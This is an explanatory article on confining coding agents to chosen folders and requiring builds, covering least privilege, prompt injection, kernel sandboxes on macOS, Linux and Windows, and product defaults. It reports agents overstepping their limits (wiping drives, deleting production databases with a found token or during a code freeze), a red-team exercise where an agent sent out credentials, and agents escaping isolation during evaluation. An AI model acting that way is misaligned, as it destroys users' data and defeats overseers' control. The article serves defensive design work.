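# Limiting what a coding agent may change: folder restrictions and required builds

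## What does least privilege mean for a program that writes and runs code?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a software project and runs commands in it. Earlier programming assistants suggested lines of code, and a programmer decided whether to keep them. A coding agent changes the files directly, so a mistake can delete work or break a login page before anyone has read the change. Two limits reduce that danger. One restricts the agent's writing to chosen folders. The other blocks a change unless the project still builds, meaning its source code can still be turned into a runnable program. The folder limit applies an old rule of computer security, least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task needs.

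### The agent loop

Programmers usually keep a project in a repository, a folder with a record of past changes. It holds the source code, a build recipe that lists the steps for turning that code into a program, and tests, which are small programs that run parts of the project and check the results against the right answers. After finishing a change, a programmer opens a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review before they merge it into the main version. A continuous integration (CI) service builds and tests each proposal on a separate machine, following instructions that are usually in the repository too.

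A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so an ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries out the edits and commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, one of which runs shell commands (typed instructions that start programs). The model returns either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call. The harness performs any requested call, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, repeating this until a reply contains no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls, and the main result is often the edited code on the user's machine rather than the closing message.

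Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a rounding error in the folder `services/billing`. The code there rounds the tax on each line of an invoice before adding the lines up, so three lines with 33.4 cents of tax each come to 99 cents instead of a dollar. The agent would roughly follow the steps for fixing failing tests in *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. But the repository holds more than the billing code, and it sits on the programmer's laptop, where the home folder contains key files that give access to the company's servers without a password.

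| Within the agent's reach | Purpose | What the rounding fix needs |
|---|---|---|
| `services/billing` | Computes invoices | Read and change |
| `services/auth` | Logs customers in | Nothing |
| Shared library | Code that both services use | Read; change only if the fault lies there |
| Tests | Check both services | Read and run; perhaps add one |
| Build recipe | Turns source code into a program | Read and run |
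| CI files | Instruct the CI service | Nothing |
| Access keys in the home folder | Open the company's servers | Nothing |

How much harm a fault in this loop can do depends on when a person checks the agent's work. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, sort programming tools into six levels, from autocomplete at level 0 to agents that start maintenance work on their own at level 5. They single out levels 3 and 4. At level 3 the agent begins to run commands, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At level 4 the person approves only the finished result, such as a pull request, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it. The same product can be at either level, depending on how it is used. The billing agent is at level 3 if the programmer approves each command, and at level 4 if the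 programmer lets it run and reviews only the pull request.

### Three principles from 1975

The rules for limiting a program's access predate language models by decades. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for keeping people's information safe from one another when many of them shared one large computer. Three of these principles apply directly to coding agents.

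Least privilege requires every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder justify it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and secondarily as a guard against misuse. If someone does misuse a privilege, investigators also have fewer programs to examine.

Under denial by default, which Saltzer and Schroeder call "fail-safe defaults", a program has no access until a rule grants it. They favor this approach because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone leaves a needed folder off an allowlist, which names everything the program may reach, the program fails and somebody soon notices. A denylist permits everything it doesn't name, so if someone forgets to list the folder with the access keys, the program still works and the gap can go unnoticed in ordinary use for years.

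Complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". This applies during startup and crash recovery as well as normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed.

Least privilege applies to coding agents with little adaptation. *SkillScope* (2026) quotes the US standards institute NIST as extending the principle to "processes acting on behalf of users", which include coding agents.

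### What an agent inherits

Most operating systems attach permissions to a user account, and a program that the user starts can generally do whatever the user can. That works reasonably well for a text editor, whose makers decided in advance what it does. A coding agent's harness also runs under the user's account. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The University of Vermont warns in its help page *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* that the product comes with no file restrictions configured, so a shell command can reach authentication keys or protected university data.

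In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits a file or runs most commands. In automatic mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions and blocks those it classes as unsafe. These checks control whether a command runs, but they don't limit what it can access once it is running. Anthropic notes in its security documentation that a command the user approves "can still write anywhere your user account can".

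An agent with this inheritance breaks least privilege. The rounding fix calls for changes in one folder, perhaps two, but the agent can change every row of the table and the programmer's photographs. It also breaks denial by default, because nobody granted it access to `services/auth`, which came with the account. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, describe coding agents as inverting this default, since they inherit files, credentials and network access at installation and then take in text from untrusted sources. Complete mediation survives only formally. The operating system still checks each attempt to open a file, but it checks against the programmer's permissions, so it nearly always allows the attempt.

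People and programs commonly had more access than they needed long before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. These extra permissions persist because the people and programs that hold them mostly never use them. An agent can't be relied on to leave them unused, since the paper also reports that agents often pick a tool with broad privileges when a narrower one would do.

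Least privilege is hard to apply to a coding agent partly because nobody knows which permissions it needs until the task arrives. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. The app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation, and others can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has only a sentence from its user. In the paper's example, a request to comment on one issue in a project tracker calls for write access to one comment box and nothing else in the tracker. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs that write access. Likewise, the agent in the billing repository does not need `services/auth` today but may need it tomorrow, when a customer cannot log in. A set of permitted folders therefore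 only approximates least privilege, and somebody has to draw it up for the task.

### The chance of a failure and the size of the damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, sorts the risks from agents by source. A user may misuse the agent, maliciously or carelessly, for instance by ordering a destructive command without understanding it. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. In the billing case, the model might rewrite the shared library or delete the test that keeps failing. Finally, an outsider may attack the agent through its tools, its network connection or the files it reads.

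Attacks through what the agent reads are called prompt injection. The model takes text in a file, web page or message as an instruction, although the user did not give it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is so hard to prevent. A database can keep the commands it executes apart from the data it stores, and programmers used that separation to bring SQL injection under control. A language model has no such separation. It predicts what comes next in a single run of text, whether a given sentence came from its user or from a stranger. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and an applicant hides a line of text telling the model to approve the application. For the billing agent, the line could be in the documentation of a package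 that the project uses.

David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Anyone whose text the billing agent reads may be able to use the programmer's access. He doubts the problem will ever be fully solved, and advises designers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack.

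Anthropic divides the problem in the same way, into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which the company calls the blast radius. Better training and screening have lowered the likelihood a good deal. On one test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5 to 6% of cases after a hundred adaptive attempts. On another Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The model that reviews actions in Claude Code's automatic mode misses about 17% of overeager ones.

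Even if each hostile text is unlikely to compromise an agent, the risk grows with the number it reads. If each text independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 1,000, that is about 63%. Real attacks are not independent and most agents will meet far fewer, so this figure is an illustration, not a forecast. It shows why a low failure rate is not enough to make unrestricted access safe.

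Limits on access don't change *p*, but they reduce what a success is worth. They can do this whatever led to the request, because the check only compares the requested file with a list. In an exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Defences in the model are triggered by departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in such a case, with a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach and a network boundary that blocks the sending.

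The same reasoning applies to writing. An agent's write scope is the set of files and folders it can change. If that scope is only `services/billing`, the agent can't change `services/auth`, whether because the model overreaches or because it follows an injected instruction. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), which is about another tool-using agent, makes this argument for both injected instructions and the agent's own mistaken plans. A write scope protects less well against misuse by the user, since a programmer who sets it can usually widen it and may do so carelessly. It also doesn't protect the files inside it. An agent confined to `services/billing` can still write code that overcharges every customer, which is one reason to check the change itself, beginning with whether the project still builds.

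### Alteration and disclosure

Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished three things an intruder might do: read information, change it, or prevent its rightful users from getting at it. They pointed out that someone can change information without seeing it. Read and write permissions are therefore separate, and a system can grant either without the other.

Folder limits on writing protect files from being changed or deleted, but they do little to prevent disclosure. Claude Code, for example, offers a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces on the files and network addresses a process can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands in the sandbox can by default write only to the working folder and its subfolders, but they can read almost the entire computer. With those settings, the billing agent could not overwrite the access keys in the home folder, but it could read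 all of them. Keeping the keys secret requires a limit on reading, or on the network connections through which a copy could leave.

The two kinds of protection still depend on each other. Anthropic warns that an agent without network limits could send out the keys, and that an agent without file limits could tamper with system files to gain network access. Disclosure can also lead to alteration, because someone with the programmer's stolen key may be able to change `services/auth` from another machine, where the laptop's write scope has no effect.

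## What damage have coding agents done with too much write access?

In 2025 and 2026, coding agents wiped home folders, a disk partition and several live databases. In the best-documented cases, nobody was attacking the agent. Some losses came from a mistaken command that reached outside the project, and a folder limit would have stopped most of that damage. Others happened when an agent with working access to a database exceeded its instructions, which a folder limit would not have prevented. A build check would have prevented none of these losses, because the data was gone before anyone proposed a change.

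### Mistaken commands

In November 2025, Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent, deleted the entire D: drive of a user called Tassos M, according to the AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE* page. He had wanted to restart a server, which meant first clearing the project's cache of temporary files, according to Windows Central. The agent ran its delete command on the top level of the drive instead of the cache folder, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. He had switched on Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. If the agent had been allowed to write only to the project folder, the command could have destroyed the project but nothing else on the drive.

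Very small slips can cause serious damage. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the contents of a user's Mac after it added the symbol for the home folder to a list of three project folders it meant to remove (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In July 2026, Codex users running OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost files. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the investor Matt Shumer lost "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac and acknowledged using full-access mode. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, the model tried to change HOME, the variable programs use to find the user's home folder, so that it pointed to a temporary folder. It made a mistake and deleted the home folder itself. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Sottiaux wrote that this "most commonly occurs" with full access on and both the sandbox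 and the automatic reviewer off. OpenAI calls such deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

Codex's sandbox allows writing only in the project folder by default, so it should have blocked this deletion. In July, Vaughan (2026) stated in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that none of the reported deletions happened while the sandbox was on. In September, a Mac user wrote in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that a friend's Documents folder had emptied on the day they first used the Codex app, and that the log showed the restricted setting. The report is unconfirmed, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the agent deleted the files.

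A folder limit might not have helped in another case from September 2026, which is known only from one Reddit post that has since been deleted. A developer had asked Claude Code to repair software for analyzing stock-option data. One step was to rebuild a testing environment, which contained Windows junctions. These look like folders but point to files kept somewhere else. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the files it found through them, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* puts the loss at 48,218 files. The agent also damaged the data of Git, the program that keeps a project's record of past changes, so the developer couldn't restore earlier versions from it. A folder limit would have saved the files only if they were outside the permitted folder and the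 limit applied to where a junction points.

In July 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, lost files from product manager Anuraag Gupta's coding experiments after he asked it to move them to a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. When the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can rename the file to the folder's name instead, so each file overwrote the one before. Only the last file survived, Slashdot reports.

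In its closing message, which Gupta published in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, the agent said that security constraints kept it from searching outside the project folder, and that this folder was now empty. Evidently those constraints had not stopped it from moving files out. A strict limit on writing would have blocked the moves, but Gupta had asked for a new folder, so he would probably have granted access to it, and the files could still have been overwritten.

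A folder limit also doesn't protect work inside the folder. According to yurukusa's *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, three Claude Code users separately reported between April 25 and May 8, 2026, that the agent had run Git commands that destroyed changes they had not yet saved to the project's history.

### Databases and working credentials

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when a credential didn't match. It then found an access token in an unrelated file, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.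 The token, which works much like a password, was for Railway, the company that stored the data. The agent used it to send Railway a single request that deleted the database and the backups.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described how an AI agent deleted the company's production data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway did not ask for confirmation before the deletion, kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, and issued tokens that worked in both staging and production. The data was eventually recoverable. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* cautions that some details come from the chatbot's explanation, which may be wrong.

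Restricting which folders the agent could write to would not have prevented the deletion, because it happened on Railway's servers. Restricting which files the agent could read might have hidden the token, and restricting its network access might have blocked the request. Even if both had failed, a token that worked only in staging would have protected the production data.

In July 2025, the agent of Replit, a service for building apps online, deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to freeze the code, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. Lemkin had spent nine days having the agent build a web app around the database, which held business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Replit recovered the data. The freeze was only an instruction to the model and did not change the agent's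 access to the database.

A database was also involved in one of the Codex cases from July 2026. Ticong reports that the developer Bruno Lemos posted a screenshot in which GPT-5.6 Sol said it had cleared the tables of a live database because it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests run several parts of a system together, and some empty a database so that every run starts from the same state. A build check that ran these tests with the same access could have caused the same loss.

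| Incident | Agent's access | Loss | Would a folder limit have helped? | Would a build check have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, November 2025 | The user's drives, without approval | Entire D: drive | Yes, for everything outside the project | No |
| Codex (Shumer), July 2026 | The user's whole account | Nearly all files on a Mac | Yes, for everything outside the project | No |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Live files, through junctions | 48,218 files and the Git history | Only if the files lay outside the folder and the limit followed junctions | No |
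| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Project folder and the place the files went | All files but one | Only by refusing the move the user wanted | No |
| Cursor (PocketOS), April 2026 | Token for the hosting company | Production database and backups, later recovered | No | No |
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database | Business contacts, later recovered | No | No |
| Codex (Lemos), July 2026 | Live database | Contents of its tables | No | No; it might have run the same tests |

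None of these accounts involved the remaining cause, hostile text or packages. Neither a write limit nor a build check would have stopped the credential theft in Anthropic's February exercise, because copying a file doesn't change it.

In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that in July, OpenAI agents under evaluation had acted outside the environment meant to isolate them.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

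None of these reports gives a rate, because people post when they lose a drive and nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 known cases of damage without an attacker, but it doesn't give the total number of sessions either. The reports are also skewed toward losses that somebody noticed. A wrongly edited settings file may go undetected for months, and an agent that breaks a build rarely makes the news, so the column of "No" answers in the table is weak evidence of how useful build checks are.

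Experiments can supply the missing total, though their tasks are artificial and the research is recent. A July survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), lists only one paper that measures unrequested actions on harmless tasks. In that paper, *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four products on 500 such tasks. Each task contained at least one trap, an action that might seem useful but that the user had not authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production passwords. The trap is deleting the settings file. A folder limit wouldn't prevent this, because the file is in the same folder as the junk that the agent is supposed to delete.

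A fixed program judged about 7,500 runs using logs and copies of the files. The rate of unauthorized action averaged 10.8% across combinations of product and model, but it varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorized actions in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before continuing. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that the program had missed no unauthorized actions, but about a quarter of the runs it had flagged were false alarms, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

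The wording of the task mattered too. In a smaller set of 76 tasks, Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 triggered a trap in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't spell out what the user had authorized, and in none when it did. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points in the larger and more varied set.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied vague requests more closely. They wrote 32 versions, some exact and some vague, of each of 69 software operations tasks, such as clearing old build files or restarting a service. The agents ran without asking for confirmation. Depending on the product and model, they acted on the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's headline figure of 55.8 to 67.8% covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

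Most of the trouble came from requests that didn't specify exactly what to act on. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe and correct when the request named its target in full, compared with 8.6% when it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several candidates. Signs that a mistake would hit a shared production system barely changed how often the agents went ahead (64.0% of runs with them, 65.5% without). Ji and colleagues deliberately made the requests vague, so these figures measure how agents handle vagueness and aren't rates for everyday work.

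OpenAI saw the same kind of guess in its own tests. Vaughan recounts that a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines (simulated computers) 1, 2 and 3, and it deleted 5, 6 and 7 without asking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* reports that the model goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though at a low absolute rate. Vaughan gives the rate of destructive behavior in OpenAI's simulation as 0.019%, up from 0.003%. He treats this as a rate per action, which would mean that an agent taking 1,000 actions a day does something destructive about once every five days. If the rate is per task, destructive behavior would be much less frequent.

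*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 7,400 routine tasks drawn from 115 real projects, such as writing a function, moving it to another file, deleting a file or running a test. None of the tasks are designed as traps. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, by now an old model, made no unrequested deletions when writing functions, but made them in 12% of the file-management tasks. In some of those tasks, the agent has to find and remove one stray file, so choosing the wrong file counts as an unrequested deletion. It changed unrelated files in 1% of the function-writing tasks and about 8% of the other tasks.

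OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed unrelated files in 30% of the tasks that only asked it to run or test a function. Do and colleagues trace this to its file tool, which combines reading with writing and keeps write access even when the task needs only reading. This violates the principle of least privilege. The benchmark also showed damage that a build check can catch. Agno, another open-source agent, left files with invalid syntax in up to 58.5% of the function-writing runs, and agents that moved a function often overlooked other files that referred to it.

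Telling the agents to be careful didn't reliably help. When Do and colleagues added written rules to the prompt, the average rate of misbehavior, which also counts failed tasks and files left unread, fell from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands and rose from 12.8% to 13.0% in another agent, smolagents. Combining the rules with narrower tools chosen for each task lowered the rates to 12.3% in OpenHands and 6.1% in smolagents. OpenHands still had its ordinary file editor and shell commands, and could use them to make unrequested changes.

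## How does the operating system confine an agent to chosen folders?

A sandbox works at a lower level than the written rules and narrower tools that Do and colleagues tested. Programs can access the disk only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks each request against the permissions of the user's account. For a sandboxed command, the kernel also applies a list of permitted folders and blocks writes anywhere else.

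### Instructions, harness rules and kernel checks

A programmer could tell the billing agent to change nothing outside `services/billing`. This instruction becomes part of the text the model reads, and the model will usually follow it, but nothing enforces it. For example, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database during a code freeze. The makers of Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, also say that instructions do very little against prompt injection.

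A rule in the harness is firmer because an ordinary program applies it. When the model requests a command, the harness compares the text with a pattern, and it might refuse every command that begins with `git`. But a shell offers many ways to write the same command, and a script can run `git` without the word appearing in the request. Zed, which has offered such rules for some time, concludes that no set of them can replace a sandbox. They fall short even when nobody is trying to get around them. For example, the text `make test` doesn't show which files the command will change, because that depends on the build recipe and every program the recipe starts.

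The kernel checks the file operations that result from a command, not the command's wording. The OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (May 2026) that each process passes its limits to the processes it starts. If `make test` starts a compiler and the compiler starts a third program, the same folder limits apply to all three.

### Two writes under one policy

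Suppose the repository is in `/Users/ana/shop` on a Mac, and its owner, Ana, starts Codex in the `services/billing` folder with these settings:

```toml
sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"
approval_policy = "on-request"

[sandbox_workspace_write]
writable_roots = ["/Users/ana/shop/tests/billing"]
network_access = false
```

The first line lets commands write in the folder where Codex starts and in the computer's temporary folders. The second lets the agent ask Ana when it needs more access. `writable_roots` also lets commands write in the folder for billing tests, and the last line blocks them from using the network.

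The agent has found the rounding error in `invoice.py`, and the correction goes through these steps:

1. The model returns a tool call containing a shell command that edits `invoice.py`.
2. The harness turns the settings into a sandbox profile and starts the command under it.
3. The editing program asks the kernel to open `/Users/ana/shop/services/billing/invoice.py` for writing.
4. The kernel confirms that Ana's account may change the file and that the file is in a writable folder, so it opens the file and the program writes the new line.
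5. The harness adds the program's output to the conversation, and the model goes on to run the tests.

One of the tests tries to save a cache file in `/Users/ana/.billing-cache`. Ana's account has permission to write there, but the folder isn't on the list of allowed folders, so the kernel doesn't create the file and returns an error, typically "Operation not permitted" on a Mac. The test program prints the error and the harness passes it to the model, which can move the cache to a temporary folder or ask Ana for access.

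A command to delete the whole home folder would fail in the same way for each file outside the two writable folders, `services/billing` and `tests/billing`, but it would still empty those two.

### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is the sandbox built into macOS. The program `sandbox-exec` runs a command under a profile, a text that specifies which operations to allow or refuse. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses a profile that matches the mode the user has chosen.

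The command still runs on the Mac's own kernel, with the user's real files and installed programs. A compiler that works outside the sandbox will therefore usually work inside it, but the command also runs alongside other programs. Mac programs often ask system services to do things for them, and some of those services can start a program outside the sandbox. According to *Sandboxing*, the Zed editor's documentation of the feature, sandboxed commands can contact only the services on a list of those that developer tools need. The blocked services include those that launch programs, read the clipboard or record sound.

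### Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

The Linux kernel can give a process its own view of part of the system, known as a namespace. A mount namespace covers the folder tree. Bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`, is a small program that sets up namespaces and then runs something inside them. Zed's announcement gives the simplest case:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / -- echo hello
```

This creates a view in which the entire file system appears read-only and runs `echo hello` in it. Without `--ro-bind / /`, the view would contain no `echo` program to run. To permit writing, a harness adds a `--bind` option for each folder, which places that folder in the view in writable form. A minimal command for the billing tests would look like this:

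```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
  --bind /home/ana/shop/services/billing /home/ana/shop/services/billing \
  --unshare-net \
  -- make test
```

The option `--unshare-net` adds a network namespace with no outside connection. If a test now tries to write to the home folder, it gets the error "Read-only file system", because the home folder is mounted read-only inside the sandbox.

Landlock restricts access to files without changing which files a program sees. A program uses it to give up access to everything except the folders it lists, for itself and for the programs it starts later. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel. It can block a whole kind of request, such as opening a network connection, but it is poorly suited to restricting access by folder because the filter can't read the file name in a request.

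Products combine these parts differently and change the combination over time. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes how Codex on Linux used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network in November 2025. OpenAI's documentation now lists bubblewrap plus seccomp as the default.

Bubblewrap builds its view of the file system before the command starts, so it can only include folders that exist by then. Anthropic notes that on Linux its sandbox runtime, the package behind Claude Code's sandbox, grants write permission only for paths that already exist. A user may therefore have to create an empty folder first. Seatbelt checks its rules when a write happens, so it can also cover files created during the session.

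Bubblewrap also depends on the Linux distribution's settings. Because attackers have used namespaces to exploit the kernel, Ubuntu has limited ordinary users' ability to create them since version 23.10. On some Ubuntu machines, the user therefore has to install a security profile for bubblewrap before any of these sandboxes will start.

### Codex's method on Windows

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users could approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or give the agent full access. Windows has several isolation features, but Wiesen found that none suited a coding agent:

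- AppContainer is for apps that know in advance exactly what they need, whereas an agent may call on any compiler, package manager or script.
- Windows Sandbox opens a disposable virtual desktop, while the agent has to work on the user's actual files with the user's tools. Windows Home doesn't include it.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. To let Codex write to the project, OpenAI would have had to mark the folder as less trusted, which would have opened it to every other program at that level.

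OpenAI instead built a sandbox from the permission lists that Windows attaches to files and folders. Each list names the identities that may use the item, and an identity doesn't have to belong to a person. Codex creates one called `sandbox-write` and gives it permission to write in the working folder and any others the user has chosen. It then runs commands under a write-restricted token, which makes Windows check every write twice. The account running the command must have permission, and so must at least one identity on a separate list that includes `sandbox-write`. A write to `invoice.py` passes both checks, but a write to a file in the home folder would fail the second because `sandbox-write` has no write permission there.

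Restricting network access was harder. Wiesen's first version changed the settings that programs check before connecting, to send their traffic to a dead address. This stopped many ordinary tools, but any program could ignore the settings and connect directly. Windows Firewall could have blocked those connections, but it had no way to single out the agent's commands because they ran under the user's own account.

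On Windows, the current version of Codex runs the agent's commands under one of two extra accounts that it creates on the computer. The firewall blocks outgoing connections from only one of these accounts. Setting this up requires an administrator's approval. By default, one Windows account can't read another's profile folder, which would hide many of the user's private files from the agent. Codex is meant to read whatever the user can, so the setup gives the new accounts read access to the user's profile folder.

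OpenAI keeps the earlier design, which it describes as weaker, as a fallback for computers where the administrator setup isn't possible. Claude Code and Zed can instead use their Linux sandboxes inside WSL, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows. Unsloth, which makes software for running language models, uses MXC, a newer Microsoft mechanism that comes with Windows 11 from version 24H2. Unsloth reports a delay of 164 milliseconds per tool call with MXC, compared with 110 for Seatbelt and 50 for bubblewrap.

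### Containers and virtual machines

The sandboxes above leave the agent on the user's computer, alongside the user's tools. OpenAI chose this deliberately. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) presents the design as a way to run commands on the user's machine within limits the user controls. The alternative is to give the agent a separate environment and bring the project into it.

A container has its own folder tree and its own copies of the tools. It contains files from the host computer only if the user mounts their folder, making it appear inside the container. A container therefore limits reading as well as writing. If Ana mounts only the repository, her access keys aren't in the container for the agent to read. The container still uses the host's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let a program escape the container.

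A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. Anthropic rates virtual machines as the strongest separation and recommends them when a security policy requires the agent to have a different kernel from the host. A full virtual machine is cumbersome for a short task, but stripped-down ones, called microVMs, are more practical. *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) describes packaging a coding agent to run in a microVM.

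The agent can still access files inside either environment. OpenAI warns that if a user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

| Mechanism | What it restricts | What the command shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Files, network and contact with system services | Kernel, installed tools and the user's real files |
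| Bubblewrap | Which folders a command can see and change; network | Kernel and every folder in the view |
| Landlock | File operations outside the listed folders | Kernel and the ordinary view of the file system |
| Seccomp | Kinds of request to the kernel | Kernel and whatever the remaining requests can reach |
| Codex on Windows | Writes through permission lists; network through a firewall | Kernel, installed tools and most readable files |
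| Container | Host files that the user hasn't mounted; network if configured | Kernel and mounted folders |
| Virtual machine | Host files that the user hasn't mounted; network if configured | Hardware and mounted folders |

### Default settings in four products

The same mechanism can protect a lot or very little, depending on how a product sets it up. The table compares Codex, Claude Code and Zed with Kilo, a coding agent for the VS Code editor and the command line. Every row except the first describes the products with their sandboxes on. The entries come mainly from OpenAI's and Zed's documentation, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* and Kilo's *Sandboxing*. All four products keep certain files inside the writable folders read-only.

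| | Codex | Claude Code | Zed | Kilo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | Yes | No | Yes, since version 1.14 | No |
| Writable folders | Working folder and temporary folders | Working folder, a temporary folder and folders the user has added | Open project folders and a temporary folder | Working folder and Kilo's own data folders |
| Readable folders | Almost everything | Most of the computer, including credential files | Most of the file system | Everything the user can read |
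| Network for commands | Off | Through a proxy whose list of allowed hosts starts empty | Blocked until the user approves | Blocked, except for hosts the user has listed |
| If the sandbox can't start | On Linux, a warning at startup | On native Windows, which it doesn't support, commands run without it | On Linux, a command may run without it, with a warning | The tool doesn't run |

By default, all four confine changes to roughly the project and leave nearly everything else readable, so the billing agent could read Ana's access keys in any of them. Kilo's documentation calls its sandbox "a write boundary, not a privacy boundary", which fits the default settings of all four. Codex and Claude Code let the user block reading of particular paths.

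They differ more in what happens when the sandbox can't be enforced. Kilo refuses to run a tool whose limits it can't enforce, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access by default, but it protects only users who have turned the sandbox on. Zed's sandbox is on by default, but on a Linux machine where bubblewrap doesn't work, the agent's commands may run with the user's full access. Zed shows a warning in the command's output, but a person who has left the agent to work alone is unlikely to see it in time. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that if bubblewrap is missing, Codex tries a bundled helper, which also needs permission to create namespaces.

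A sandbox can start without errors and still not enforce the intended policy. Anthropic's sandbox runtime refuses to start if its settings file is invalid, but if the file is missing, it starts with its built-in limits. Anthropic warns that a clean start therefore doesn't prove the user's own settings loaded. Users can test the policy directly by trying a write that it should block. Codex provides the `codex sandbox` command for this purpose, which runs any other command under Codex's sandbox limits.

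### Tools outside the boundary

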